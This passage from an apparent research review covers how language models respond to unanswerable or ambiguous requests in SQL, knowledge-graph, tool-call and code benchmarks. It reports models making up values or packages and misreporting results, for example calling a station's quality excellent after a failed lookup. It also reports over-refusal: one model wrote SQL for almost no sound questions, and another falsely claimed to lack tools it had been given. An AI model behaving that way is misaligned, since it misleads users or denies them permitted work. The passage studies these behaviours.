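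The models behind these averages differed widely. With the warning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the sound questions. DeepSeek V3.2 detected 89.8% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 45.5% of the sound questions. The assertion affected the largest Qwen3.5 model most, and that model wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the sound questions. For example, it declined to count the tweets posted on Wednesdays because the schema didn't show whether the table stored the full name of the day or an abbreviation.

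The assertion prompt leaves out the instruction to generate SQL and asks the model to explain the problem instead, so some of the fall to 0.523 may come from models leaving the SQL field empty because they followed the prompt. The validity verdicts are better evidence that the assertion misled the models. They judged only 32.1% of the sound questions valid, compared with 82.6% under the warning. LLaMA 4 Maverick often wrote SQL even for sound questions it judged invalid. It called only 36.3% of the sound questions valid but wrote SQL for 97.4% of them.

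### Ambiguous questions and unanswerable ones

Lin and colleagues report results by type of flaw only for the warning prompt. The table below groups the types by whether a correct query could exist, which differs from the benchmark's own grouping.

| Flaw | Example | Abstention | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous** | | | |
| Ambiguous term | The product with the highest "sales", which could mean orders, units or revenue | 0.210 | 0.242 |
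| Unclear intent | "The situation" with some users' followers | 0.202 | 0.193 |
| Missing condition | Coin prices on "that day", with no date given | 0.537 | 0.611 |
| **Disputable** | | | |
| Contradiction within the question | A film released both in 1945 and after 2000 | 0.920 | 0.972 |
| Undefined concept | The number of "impactful" reviews | 0.710 | 0.757 |
| **Unanswerable** | | | |
| Request that conflicts with the schema | An actor's email address | 0.881 | 0.923 |
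| Part of the schema removed | A character's superpowers, with no table linking the two | 0.568 | 0.586 |
| Operation that SQL lacks | A forecast of the genres in which directors will improve | 0.853 | 0.900 |
| Outside knowledge | Films with an Oscar nomination, which the database doesn't record | 0.830 | 0.861 |

Whether the two types in the middle have a correct query depends on the definition. A query for films released both in 1945 and after 2000 is easy to write and correctly returns nothing, so a correct query exists under the definition in ABISS. For a question about "impactful reviews", the user may only need to explain what "impactful" means.

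The mean abstention score is 0.32 for the three ambiguous types and 0.78 for the four unanswerable ones, so the overall average of 0.635 understates how often warned models decline unanswerable questions. Contradictions and impossible requests seem easier for models to detect than a vague word like "sales".

Scores under the ordinary prompt are not broken down by question type, so the low average of 0.177 might have come mostly from ambiguous questions. However, the four unanswerable types make up four ninths of the flawed questions. Even if the models had abstained on no other flawed questions, their average score on those types would be at most 0.177 × 9/4 ≈ 0.40. The average model therefore wrote SQL for most unanswerable questions too. For Claude Opus 5.5, the same limit is 0.90, so its score on unanswerable questions could be far higher than its overall score.

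A low abstention score on ambiguous questions isn't always a bad sign either. Dong and colleagues built PRACTIQ, a set of about 2,800 conversations that cover four kinds of ambiguous question and four kinds of unanswerable one. They made most of the questions ambiguous or unanswerable by altering the database rather than the question. For instance, they replaced a single column with separate columns for standing and seating capacity. The assistant in these conversations usually asks which one the user wants, but for some questions the reference answer is a query that returns both.

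PremiseSQL scores a query of that kind as zero. Asked "What are all the titles?" about a database that had titles for both songs and albums, Claude Opus 5.5 noted the ambiguity and wrote a query for both. It got 0 for abstention. That may be a little harsh, although the query put all the titles in one column without labeling which were songs. A similar compromise isn't possible for the email address, because there is no second column to include.

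### When the prompt explains how to decline

*Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller test, with 80 questions for OncoMX, a cancer research database with 25 tables. The questions, written with the help of GPT-4o, fall into eight categories of ten, and half are ambiguous. The only model tested was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained explicit rules for when to return the phrase "unanswerable question" instead of SQL.

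With the rules alone, the model gave the right response to 37% of the 80 questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped, and the mixture mattered:

| Added to the rules | Average detection |
|---|---|
| Examples of unanswerable questions only | 0.43 |
| Examples of answerable questions only | 0.49 |
| Both | close to 0.8 |

Answerable examples helped more than unanswerable ones, perhaps because seeing which questions the database can answer gave the model a better idea of the limits of the schema, but Saxer and colleagues didn't test this. The mixed examples didn't noticeably lower accuracy on a separate set of 99 answerable questions, which was about 0.6 whether or not the prompt included unanswerable examples.

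Much of the gain came from ambiguous questions. With the rules alone, the model detected about half of the questions with missing context, such as "What are the genes that cause it?", and with mixed examples it detected them all. Detection of questions with an unclear comparison, such as "Which biomarkers are more reliable?", reached 0.9. Detection rose from 0.6 to 0.65 to nearly perfect for questions about missing columns, questions outside the database's subject and questions that no SQL could answer. But it never exceeded 0.3 for questions that could refer to more than one column. The best result for missing values was 0.5, or five out of ten questions, and Saxer and colleagues explain that a schema lists columns but not their values.

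Some of those five failures are debatable, because researchers disagree about whether a question is unanswerable when it mentions a value that isn't in the data. Saxer and colleagues count a question about genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues" as unanswerable. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, counted a refusal as a mistake in a similar case. Claude Opus 5.5 was asked when Roma hosted the Olympic Games and declined because Roma did not appear in the rows it could see.

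The figure of 0.8 may also be too high for ordinary use. For each question, Saxer and colleagues picked the most similar unanswerable examples from the other 79 questions in the same test, so the model was probably often given an example of the same kind as the question. A company could not arrange this for questions its users haven't asked yet.

#### Explaining as a third choice

ABISS, by Sullutrone and colleagues, goes further by making refusal one of the model's regular options. In each turn, the tested model writes SQL, asks the user a clarifying question, or gives feedback explaining why the question has no answer. The prompt always describes answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions and the response that suits each. A language model plays the user, and the conversation ends when the tested model writes SQL or gives feedback.

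Ten models took part. On the questions built from BIRD databases, their average feedback accuracy was 82.4%, and on those from Spider it was 84.1%. These figures come from a version of the test in which the model first sorts the question into one of 13 categories and then sees its own verdict during the conversation. The definition is

feedback accuracy = accepted explanations of unanswerable questions / (all unanswerable questions + other questions that got feedback)

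A panel of three models, given the intended explanation, accepts or rejects each explanation by majority vote. If a model tells the user that an answerable question has no answer, the denominator grows and the score falls. The 82.4% therefore reflects how often models declined unanswerable questions and explained why correctly, as well as how often they declined answerable ones.

In practice, it mostly measures whether models decline to write a query, because the panel accepted more than 97% of the explanations they gave for unanswerable questions. Human annotators agreed with the panel's verdict on 95% of a sample. In the version with the least help, where models saw neither a category nor the definitions, they gave feedback on 80.9% of the unanswerable questions from BIRD and 83.9% of those from Spider, so at most about a fifth ended in SQL.

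The ABISS result looks like the reverse of the PremiseSQL result. Better models can't be the reason, because the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was tested on both. Its feedback accuracy in ABISS was 88.3% on the BIRD questions. In PremiseSQL, its abstention score under the ordinary prompt was 0.153, so its average on the four unanswerable types can be at most 0.34.

Several differences between the tests could contribute:

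- **Instructions.** The model in ABISS knows that unanswerable questions exist and what to do about them. With the PremiseSQL warning, which is much less informative, the same Qwen model's abstention score rose to 0.708 on the same questions.
- **Ambiguity.** A third or more of the PremiseSQL questions are ambiguous, and models rarely decline those. ABISS scores ambiguous questions separately.
- **Easy cases.** One of the four unanswerable categories in ABISS consists of questions unrelated to the database. A stock sentence saying that the database lacks the necessary information would pass as an explanation for about 97% of them.

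No experiment has separated these effects, but the jump from 0.153 to 0.708 suggests that the prompt accounts for much of the gap.

The remaining failures in ABISS mainly involve missing outside knowledge or a missing relation between tables. Without a category or definitions to guide them, models wrote SQL for about a third of these questions. When outside knowledge was missing, models tended to make up a number. One query took "gold badge" to mean a reputation of at least 1,000. Across all versions of the test, 64% of the SQL for such questions used a number that appeared in neither the question nor the supplied notes, and 78% of these queries returned rows. Missing relations remained the hardest category even when the prompt named the correct category, with 17% of conversations on the BIRD questions still ending in SQL. Most of that SQL joined the tables by some other route.

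As in PremiseSQL, models sometimes recognised that a question was unanswerable but did not decline it. Models that classified the question correctly still wrote SQL in 10.5% of conversations when they could not see their classification, and in 2.0% when the prompt repeated it.

Asking clarifying questions made models more likely to write SQL for unanswerable requests. After asking, models ended with SQL in 51% of conversations, compared with 24% when they had to respond to the same requests immediately. The simulated user gives a fixed refusal to any clarifying question about an unanswerable request, and the models seem to have guessed after receiving it. Real users might give more helpful replies, such as saying that they don't know what the database contains.

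Models again detected ambiguity less reliably than unanswerability. They recognised 85% to 89% of the unanswerable questions but classified about half of the ambiguous ones as answerable. They also recognised 98% to 99% of the answerable questions, so having the other categories as options did not make them reject too many of these, unlike the assertion prompt in PremiseSQL.

### How penalties changed the picture in 2024

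Earlier systems often looked acceptable until someone counted their errors. Lee and colleagues showed this with TrustSQL, whose reliability score subtracts a penalty c for each wrong query. One of their systems used GPT-4o to filter out unanswerable questions and DIN-SQL, a method that breaks the task into steps, to write the SQL with GPT-3.5. On 952 questions about flights, half of them unanswerable, its scores were:

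| Penalty for a wrong query | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4 |
| 10 | −304.1 |
| 952 (the number of questions) | about −34,700 |

With no penalty, the GPT system scores above the 50 it would earn by refusing every question, but with a penalty of 10 it scores far below 50.

The terrible score came almost entirely from wrong SQL for questions that did have an answer. The score drops by 365.5 points when the penalty rises from 0 to 10, so 36.55% of the responses, or 348, must have been wrong queries. Lee and colleagues also report scores for the answerable questions alone, and the same subtraction gives 342 wrong queries there. The system can therefore have written SQL for only six of the 476 unanswerable questions, which means the filter worked very well on this dataset.

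A system without a separate filter gives a better idea of how a model of that period behaved. Lee and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 similar answerable and unanswerable questions, with the unanswerable ones marked, and let it decide whether to write a query. By the same calculation, it wrote SQL for 155 of the 476 unanswerable questions about flights (33%) and 420 of the 934 about health records (45%).

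Filters also missed some questions that closely resembled answerable ones. In another system, GPT-4o checked the question before GPT-3.5 wrote the SQL, then checked the query for errors. The question about average attendance capacity passed both checks, and the substitute query returned 1326.4 from the real orchestra database.

### Invented questions in invented proportions

All of these questions come from researchers or from models working for them, which probably makes the flaws easier to see. Two types in PremiseSQL involve missing parts of the schema. In the first, GPT-5.1 rewrote the question to ask for something the database didn't have, and warned models scored 0.881 for abstention. In the second, the question was unchanged but part of the schema was removed, and they scored 0.568. Questions from users who don't know the schema are arguably closer to the second type, since they sound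 natural and only the data are missing. However, the questions with a reduced schema did not go through the usual review, so some may still have been answerable from what remained, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

Filtering has the same effect. Reviewers kept fewer than one in six of the candidates for the other eight types in PremiseSQL. The instructions for the automatic review were to reject anything borderline, though real users presumably ask many borderline questions.

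The model that writes a benchmark's questions can also affect the results. Sullutrone and colleagues normally had three models write and check the questions for ABISS. When they had Qwen3.5 do everything, including playing the user, its accuracy on answerable and ambiguous questions rose by 6.8 points, while the accuracy of the two other models they tested fell. In a further run, they traced the gain to the questions. PremiseSQL used GPT-5.1 for its rewriting, which might shift comparisons between OpenAI's models and others, but nobody has checked.

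Abstention also depends on how the prompt is worded. In PremiseSQL, the average abstention score ranged from 0.177 to 0.936 across three wordings of the prompt, with identical questions. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst models under any one wording. A single rate for how often models write SQL when they shouldn't therefore describes their behavior under one prompt. None of these benchmarks samples the prompts that companies use in their own products, which may well include instructions about missing data.

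The benchmarks also use artificial proportions, with half of the questions flawed in PremiseSQL and half unanswerable in TrustSQL, to make the groups easy to compare. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic, including ambiguous ones. If that product received 1,000 questions and its model behaved like the PremiseSQL average, again treating the abstention score as a rate, adding the warning would stop about 92 queries for the 200 flawed questions. It would also leave 68 more of the 800 sound questions without SQL, including about 49 that would otherwise have had a correct result. If only 5% of the questions were flawed, the warning would stop about 23 queries for flawed questions and leave 81 more sound questions without SQL.

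## Benchmarks of knowledge-graph queries, tool calls and code

Models also respond to unanswerable requests with knowledge-graph queries, tool calls and ordinary code. The rates in these settings can't be meaningfully ranked against each other or against those for SQL, because the benchmarks count different things. The main knowledge-graph benchmark checks whether a query exactly matches a reference, and the main tool-call benchmark checks whether the model made any call at all. The code benchmark counts code that relies on something false, even if the model added a warning.

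### Knowledge graphs

Patidar and colleagues built the GrailQAbility benchmark by deleting parts of Freebase, a large general knowledge base. They removed entity types (such as "research area"), relations, entities and single facts, in that order, because removing a type also removes the relations attached to it. Each stage ended when it had made about 8% of the questions unanswerable, for a total of 33%. To imitate real gaps, they removed obscure items more often than well-known ones. A question with several answers became unanswerable only when the deletions had cut every path to an answer.

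The test set has 2,162 unanswerable questions of the "no knowledge" kind, which a system should decline, and 1,196 of the "no answer" kind, for which it should still write the query. Patidar and colleagues tested three systems from 2021 and 2022, all far smaller than current language models. The table gives exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to the reference. The retrained versions learned from examples that included unanswerable questions, and they also declined whenever their score for a query fell below a threshold.

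| System | Training | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | Answerable only | 74.2 | 5.7 |
| | Retrained, with threshold | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| ReTraCk | Answerable only | 62.4 | 27.1 |
| | Retrained, with threshold | 57.1 | 55.5 |
| TIARA | Answerable only | 79.2 | 9.0 |
| | Retrained, with threshold | 74.0 | 69.8 |

After training on answerable questions alone, RnG-KBQA and TIARA scored 0.0% on the questions whose query no longer existed. ReTraCk did better mainly because it returns an empty query, which counts as declining, when a draft query fails to run. RnG-KBQA instead falls back on the best-ranked path in the data or on the query of a similar training question.

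These results support the argument that models write programs because their training examples contain nothing else. Retraining without the threshold raised RnG-KBQA's score on unanswerable questions from 5.7% to 59.4%. If the argument is correct, models should also make more mistakes on unanswerable questions that resemble answerable training examples, and RnG-KBQA did. With retraining and the threshold, it was right on 86.7% of unanswerable questions whose relations and types were all absent from the answerable training questions, but on only 71.0% of those where just some were absent.

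After retraining, TIARA scored 5.2 points lower on answerable questions, because it began to reject some that did have a query. Patidar and colleagues give a larger drop of about 6.5 points, but they compare TIARA's 79.2% on answerable questions with the best overall score after retraining, 72.6%, which also covers unanswerable questions.

GrailQAbility also shows how constrained decoding affects the errors models make. RnG-KBQA could invent names, and it made up a relation for cricket tournaments when the real one was missing. ReTraCk and TIARA could use only existing names, so they replaced the missing relation with another real one. Asked which power plug standards can handle more than 50 Hz, ReTraCk used the relation for rated voltage because the one for frequency was missing. For a question about which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League, the substitute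 query looked for leagues that play the same sport and returned 152 answers instead of the original seven.

Scoring only the results would have hidden many of these errors. Before retraining, RnG-KBQA's answers to unanswerable questions scored 40.1%, although only 5.7% of its outputs were correct. Many of its wrong queries happened to return an empty result, which was the correct answer to those questions.

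#### Ranking queries instead of writing them

In *RetinaQA*, Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam (2024) replaced generation with ranking in the last step. Their system builds a list of complete candidate queries, scores how well each one fits the question, and outputs "no knowledge" if even the best score is below a threshold. They chose ranking because they expected its scores to separate good queries from bad ones more reliably than a generator's probabilities do.

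Some candidate queries come from following stored facts outward from the entities in the question. Others come from templates, which the system fills with relations and types from the schema. Templates help when a fact is missing, because the correct query is still valid but the system cannot find it by following stored facts.

After training on both kinds of question, RetinaQA got 82.1% of unanswerable questions right and 75.2% of answerable ones. When Faldu and colleagues reran TIARA, it got 66.7% and 67.0%, about 15 and 8 points lower. The original study reported higher scores for TIARA, 69.8% and 74.0%, which reduce RetinaQA's lead to about 12 points on unanswerable questions and one point on answerable ones.

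Most of the improvement depended on the threshold. Without it, RetinaQA had to output its top-ranked candidate, and it got 40.1% of unanswerable questions right even though it had been trained on such questions. With the threshold but no unanswerable training examples, it got 71.2%.

#### A query for any entity and relation

Newer language models can behave like the parsers of 2018 if developers fine-tune them the same way. Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions*, fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models to write SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs. The queries ran on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph with more than 80 million entities. An earlier step in the system picks out entities and relations, and the model combines them into a query.

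Alekseev and colleagues report that the model will "always generate a query for any entity and predicate", even where the query is impossible under the graph's ontology, which sets out which relations can apply to which kinds of thing. They attribute this to training data that pair every question with a query, so they added a check that can reject a question before the model writes anything. They give no rate for unanswerable questions, so "always" describes the model's general behaviour rather than a measured 100%. Theory left open whether a general model keeps its tendency to decline after fine-tuning on programs alone, and their report suggests that these small models did not.

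### Tool calls

In an example from *T-Lens* (2026), the user asked for the area of a triangle, but the only available function calculated body mass index. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, called the function anyway and passed the triangle's height as a person's height. The function happened to have a parameter that fitted the number, much as the orchestra database had a column called `Attendance`.

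The usual test for this is the irrelevance category of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) call the leaderboard the de facto standard for evaluating function calls in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Each prompt offers functions that can't help with the request, and the model passes if it makes no call, whether it explains the problem or just replies in text. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the current version has 240 such prompts, plus 884 in its "live" part, which draws on user contributions.

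Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that leading models avoided calling a useless function in 80.2% of cases on average, and open models in 62.5%.

Later in 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *UniACE* (2026), ran the test on four models from 2025:

| Model | Irrelevance test passed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.0% |
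| Qwen3-235B | 62.7% |

These scores are no better than those of Zeng and colleagues, but the harness, the software that passes prompts to a model and carries out its calls, may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues used one harness for seven benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 93.7% in the leaderboard's own harness but 77.7% in theirs, while Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly changed, with 79.9% and 79.8%. Gemini's 16-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

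Small models can do well on this test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B passed 91.5% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 79.0% and Mistral-7B 46.0%. Llama and Mistral wrote correct calls at almost the same rate when a call was needed (55.5% and 54.5%), so that skill doesn't predict whether a model will refrain from making a call when it should.

#### High scores for the wrong reason

A model that never calls anything passes every irrelevance prompt. One reasoning model in the same study seemed to pass 97.5% of them, but it wrote its calls in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The program counted its calls as invalid and its other replies as correct abstentions. The model scored only 10.5% for correct calls, and the study left it out of the comparison.

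*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a model with 4 billion parameters whose irrelevance score rose after fine-tuning only because it had become less willing to call tools in general. In 255 of 374 cases, it claimed to have no access to a tool the prompt had just given it. Irrelevance scores therefore mean little without a score for requests that do need a call.

#### Tools that nearly fit

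Many irrelevance prompts are easy because the functions have nothing to do with the request. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) created closer mismatches for *When2Call*, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records. They gave a language model the description of a real tool and asked it for a related question that the tool couldn't answer. They also removed necessary details from other questions, so that the right response was to ask for the missing details. The test has 3,652 questions, and the possible responses are a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement that the model can't answer, or a direct answer. A direct answer is always wrong because every question needs a tool.

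A high score on the leaderboard's irrelevance prompts did not guarantee a high score on When2Call. GPT-4o passed 83.8% of the irrelevance prompts and scored 61.3% on When2Call, while GPT-4-Turbo passed only 35.6% and scored 64.3%. Ross and colleagues tested these two old models on just 300 of the When2Call questions, so the small difference between 61.3% and 64.3% means little.

When the prompt listed no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still preferred a tool call for 67% of the questions, and the Qwen 2.5 models did so for 21% to 23%. But a model that fails to decline doesn't always produce something executable. Qwen often correctly avoided a call but then made up an answer in text or asked for details that wouldn't have helped. A text-to-SQL system that can only return a query can't make this kind of error.

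Ross and colleagues suspected the training data, since public datasets contain many examples of tool calls and few of declining. They tested this by training two NVIDIA models further. The smaller one, with 4 billion parameters, passed 41.1% of irrelevance prompts after ordinary tool training. Adding examples of declining and of follow-up questions raised this to 67.5%, but its score for correct calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Another method, which trained the model to prefer the right kind of response over a wrong one, gave 77.4% on irrelevance and 54.0% on calls. With the same method, the model with 8 billion parameters went from 36.3% to 78.1% on irrelevance without losing any accuracy on calls. The training explanation therefore holds for tool calls too, at least in small models.

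An agent may also call an unsuitable tool as one step of a longer plan. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has grading rules for tasks that the available tools can't achieve. An agent passes if it acknowledges the gap and states that it can't finish the task, and fails if it finishes by working around the gap with other tools. These rules are stricter about the final outcome than the leaderboard, but they let an agent try a tool before giving up.

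### General code

A request for code can be unanswerable because it names something that doesn't exist or asks for something mathematically impossible. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 such requests, covering 24 kinds and six programming languages. They tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on these requests and on 91 similar ones that were possible.

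One request was for help using `dotenv-vault-lite` to load settings from a file. No package by that name exists on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, sample code and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also treated the package as real. A good reply would have said that the package doesn't exist and suggested a real one, because loading settings from a file is easy.

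One theoretically impossible request is to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data using a fixed amount of memory, however many there are. No package can do this, because the program must be able to tell whether each new item has appeared before, and the memory needed for that grows with the number of different items.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses using a note that explained why each request was impossible. Its grades matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses. Across all models, 54% of the responses to impossible requests were what Dasu and colleagues call hallucinations, meaning that the code relied on something that doesn't exist or was presented as doing something it couldn't. Another 31% were refusals, and the remaining 15% were acceptable for other reasons, for instance because the model corrected a misspelt name. The hallucination rate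 ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023.

The models refused a possible request only once in 1,547 responses, so they could have been much more careful.

#### Ordinary-looking requests

The rate depended heavily on the kind of request:

| Kind of request | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Fictional npm package (JavaScript) | 94% |
| Fictional Rust package | 87% |
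| Fictional system integration | 86% |
| Fictional C header file | 76% |
| Fictional Python package | 63% |
| Fictional Go module | 63% |
| Impossible efficiency claims, limits of machine learning and security myths, taken together | 42% |
| Fictional Java package or class | 33% |
| Misspelt name of a real package | 14% |
| Classic problem with a changed condition | 5% |

Models were far more likely to notice a misspelt real name than a correctly spelt fictional one. Fictional names such as `dotenv-vault-lite` look ordinary, and a model without access to the registry can only rely on memory to tell whether anyone has published them. Missing a fictional package is therefore more a gap in knowledge than a failure to read closely. The reverse is true of averaging `Attendance`, because a model answering a database question is usually given the full list of names.

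Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. Models of up to 7 billion parameters went along with 84% of these requests, compared with 32% for models of 80 billion or more. For fictional packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%, and the large models still went along with 85% of requests involving fictional npm and Rust packages. The researchers ran the smaller models in a compressed form, so size may not explain all of the difference. But size also made almost no difference to the rate for fictional packages and features within OpenAI's gpt-oss family, where it was 79% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 120-billion-parameter model.

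MiniMax-M3 was the exception among large models, with a rate of 31% for fictional packages and features. It also used its whole output allowance on reasoning for 28 of the 361 requests, so it never answered them, and eight of those 28 were possible. None of the 17 models was a closed model from a leading company, so the study doesn't show how such models would do.

#### Wording, request and model

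Dasu and colleagues worded each request in one of ten ways. Requests for an example "for our internal docs" led to hallucinations 64% of the time, and requests from someone modernising a service did so 63% of the time. The rate was 43% when the user was learning the language and 44% when the user had a "quick question". The rate for the documentation wording was 21 percentage points higher than for these last two wordings (95% interval 8 to 34).

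Wording a request as routine work may imply that somebody has already checked the package, while a question allows the answer "no". But each request appeared in only one wording, so the groups contained different requests. The wordings ranked in the same order after an adjustment for the kind of request, which reduces this concern, but requests of the same kind could still have differed between groups. Giving every model the same request in all ten wordings would settle whether the wording made the difference.

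Which request was made explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and which model answered it explained 15%. Part of this gap is due to chance, because 270 requests can fit more random variation than 17 models can. By chance alone, the requests would explain about 6% and the models less than 1%, so the request still matters about twice as much. The 34% also includes any effect of wording, because each request was worded only one way.

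Thirty-three requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and ten fooled none. Changing to a better model would therefore help with many theoretical impossibilities but not with most of the requests involving fictional packages. The choice of model also mattered less than the prompt in PremiseSQL, though the prompts there differed in their instructions.

### Which wrong outputs still run

An invented name is harmless if it always stops the program. Whether the program stops depends on who controls the list of names and whether anything checks the output against that list.

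| Setting | Who fixes the names | What happens to an invented name | Wrong output that can still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | The database's designers | The engine returns an error | A query over real but unsuitable columns |
| Knowledge graph | The graph's designers or editors | An error if the system checks names, otherwise usually an empty result | A query with a real relation in place of the missing one |
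| Tool call | The developer who lists the functions | An unknown function can't run, but an invented text value may pass | A call to a real function that doesn't help |
| General code | Nobody, since anyone can publish a package | Installing or importing it fails, unless a package with that name exists | Code that uses real packages and makes a false claim |

A plain SPARQL engine is more lenient about names than a SQL engine. It looks for stored facts that match the query, and an invented relation matches none. When Alekseev and colleagues ran their system's queries, only 27% to 51% of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset, produced an error or an empty result. The rest returned something. These figures cover wrong queries of every kind, including many for questions that had a correct query.

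Models sometimes call a function that isn't on the list, which *AgentRobustBench* (2026) labels a "ghost tool", and the harness then has nothing to run. But many functions accept any text as a parameter, so a call with a made-up value can still run. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory system in which a user asked about defects at the bonding station. The model passed a made-up identifier to a real function. The function found no rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a test of 72 tool calls, the model had made up 43% of the identifiers. The bonding station question could be answered from the data, but an unanswerable request about a station that didn't exist could go wrong in the same way.

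In general code, the two main reasons for impossibility lead to different outcomes. Dasu and colleagues used a model to grade the code without running it. By its grading, 77% of the hallucinations would fail at installation, import or the first call when the request named something fictional. When the request was theoretically impossible, 80% could compile and run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false. A program that claims an exact count in fixed memory is the closest match to the query for average attendance, since both use only real names and run without an error.

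Installing an invented package can also succeed, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent, an attack known as slopsquatting. An invented name can match an existing package by accident too. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope, but the package of that name is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

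## What the wrong programs contain

When a model writes SQL for a request it should have questioned or declined, it usually makes up whatever is missing. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures from PremiseSQL, 500 from each of the 16 models, and classified how the model had made each request look answerable. Two of the tested models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, labelled every response independently, and a label counted only if both chose it. A response could get several labels or none.

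| Label | Request | Response | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption injection | The person with ID 5 | `SELECT * FROM actor WHERE actor_id = 5;` | 72.6% |
| Context misuse | How popular is the album *Thriller*? | No SQL, because the three sample rows in the prompt don't include the album | 10.8% |
| Contradiction reinterpretation | Films released both in 1945 and after 2000 | `SELECT title FROM film WHERE year = 1945 OR year > 2000;` | 1.4% |
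| Constraint omission | Actors over 40 who were born in Italy, with no column for birthplace | `SELECT name FROM actor WHERE age > 40;` | 0.9% |

The requests about the person and the films come from PremiseSQL. The rest of the table is illustrative.

Assumption injection means choosing a value, column or meaning that neither the question nor the schema supports, when a different choice could change the answer. Matching a word to its obvious column doesn't count. In Lin and colleagues' opening example, the model silently takes "person" to mean "actor", although the schema doesn't settle which kind of person the user meant.

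Contradiction reinterpretation changes how the program combines two incompatible conditions. The user wanted films that met both conditions, but the program joins them with OR and returns films that meet either. Constraint omission drops a clear condition without replacing it. If the model had filtered on nationality instead of birthplace, the label would be assumption injection.

Context misuse is a false claim about what the database lacks. The model treats a few sample rows as the whole table, or denies that a column exists when the schema lists it. In the *Thriller* example, the real problem is that "popular" is undefined. The model could have checked for the album with `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM album WHERE title = 'Thriller';`.

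The mix of errors depends on the prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, 81.0% of failures involved assumption injection and 1.5% involved context misuse. When the prompt asserted that the question was flawed, the figures were 31.1% and 58.1%. However, Lin and colleagues also counted a refusal as a failure if it gave the wrong reason. With this second prompt, the models declined nearly all flawed questions but misidentified the flaw in 21% of responses, so most of the failures were probably refusals. The failures under the ordinary prompt are therefore a better guide to what wrong programs contain.

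Before drawing the sample, Lin and colleagues removed 4,279 responses that correctly identified the flaw but still included an answer, so the percentages exclude disclosed guesses. They also removed questions with part of the schema missing, because they could no longer tell which part each model had been given.

Ambiguous questions made up 5,153 of the 8,000 failures, and 68% of those showed assumption injection. That high rate is unsurprising, because a model that answers an ambiguous question with a single query has to pick a meaning. The rate was even higher, at 88%, for the three unanswerable types left in the sample.

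About 16% of the failures got no label. Some of these queries left out a vague condition, an error that none of the four definitions covers. Two people who labelled 300 of the responses agreed closely with the judges, but their software had already filled in the verdict wherever the two judges agreed, so this check is weaker than it looks.

### Familiar queries with a different column

Some bad guesses don't run. When Dong and colleagues removed a column and tested the older system DIN-SQL, it still used the missing column's name in its SQL, so the query would fail. The easiest way to make a guess that runs may be to keep a familiar query and change one column.

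SQL queries are certainly repetitive. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, collected 20,489 queries for 376 databases and reduced them to templates by replacing every table and column name with the word "variable" and every value with its type. This left 4,587 templates, of which 605 (13%) covered 70% of the queries. Just seven covered 10%. A stricter method, which kept tables and columns distinct, needed 24% of its templates to cover the same 70%. The two most common templates were:

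`SELECT variable FROM variable WHERE variable = string`

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM variable`

Take the request for an actor's email address. If the database had an email column, the query would follow the first template:

`SELECT email FROM actor WHERE name = 'Ann Lee';`

Without that column, the template, table, filter and name are all still right, and the model only has to put something else after SELECT. The query for average attendance capacity has the same problem, since it differs from the one for average attendance by one name. Common templates appear far more often than rare ones in a model's training queries, so when the right column is missing, the model is likely to fall back on a known template filled with known columns.

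That last step is an inference. Li and colleagues did not test unanswerable questions or whether models reuse templates, and most of their queries come from benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD, not from people at work. Common templates are also common in correct queries, so finding one in a wrong program is weak evidence that the model fell back on it. A better test would check whether wrong programs use the most common templates more often than correct programs for similar questions, as they should if models fall back on familiar templates. The labels in PremiseSQL can't be used for this test because they don't record the shape of the query.

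Some systems reuse templates on purpose. The one in *MEM-SQL* (2026) first tries to answer from stored material, including query templates, and uses the schema only if it finds nothing relevant or the model labels what it finds insufficient. An unanswerable request could therefore get an old template if the model wrongly labels the stored material sufficient.

#### Evidence from spreadsheets and puzzles

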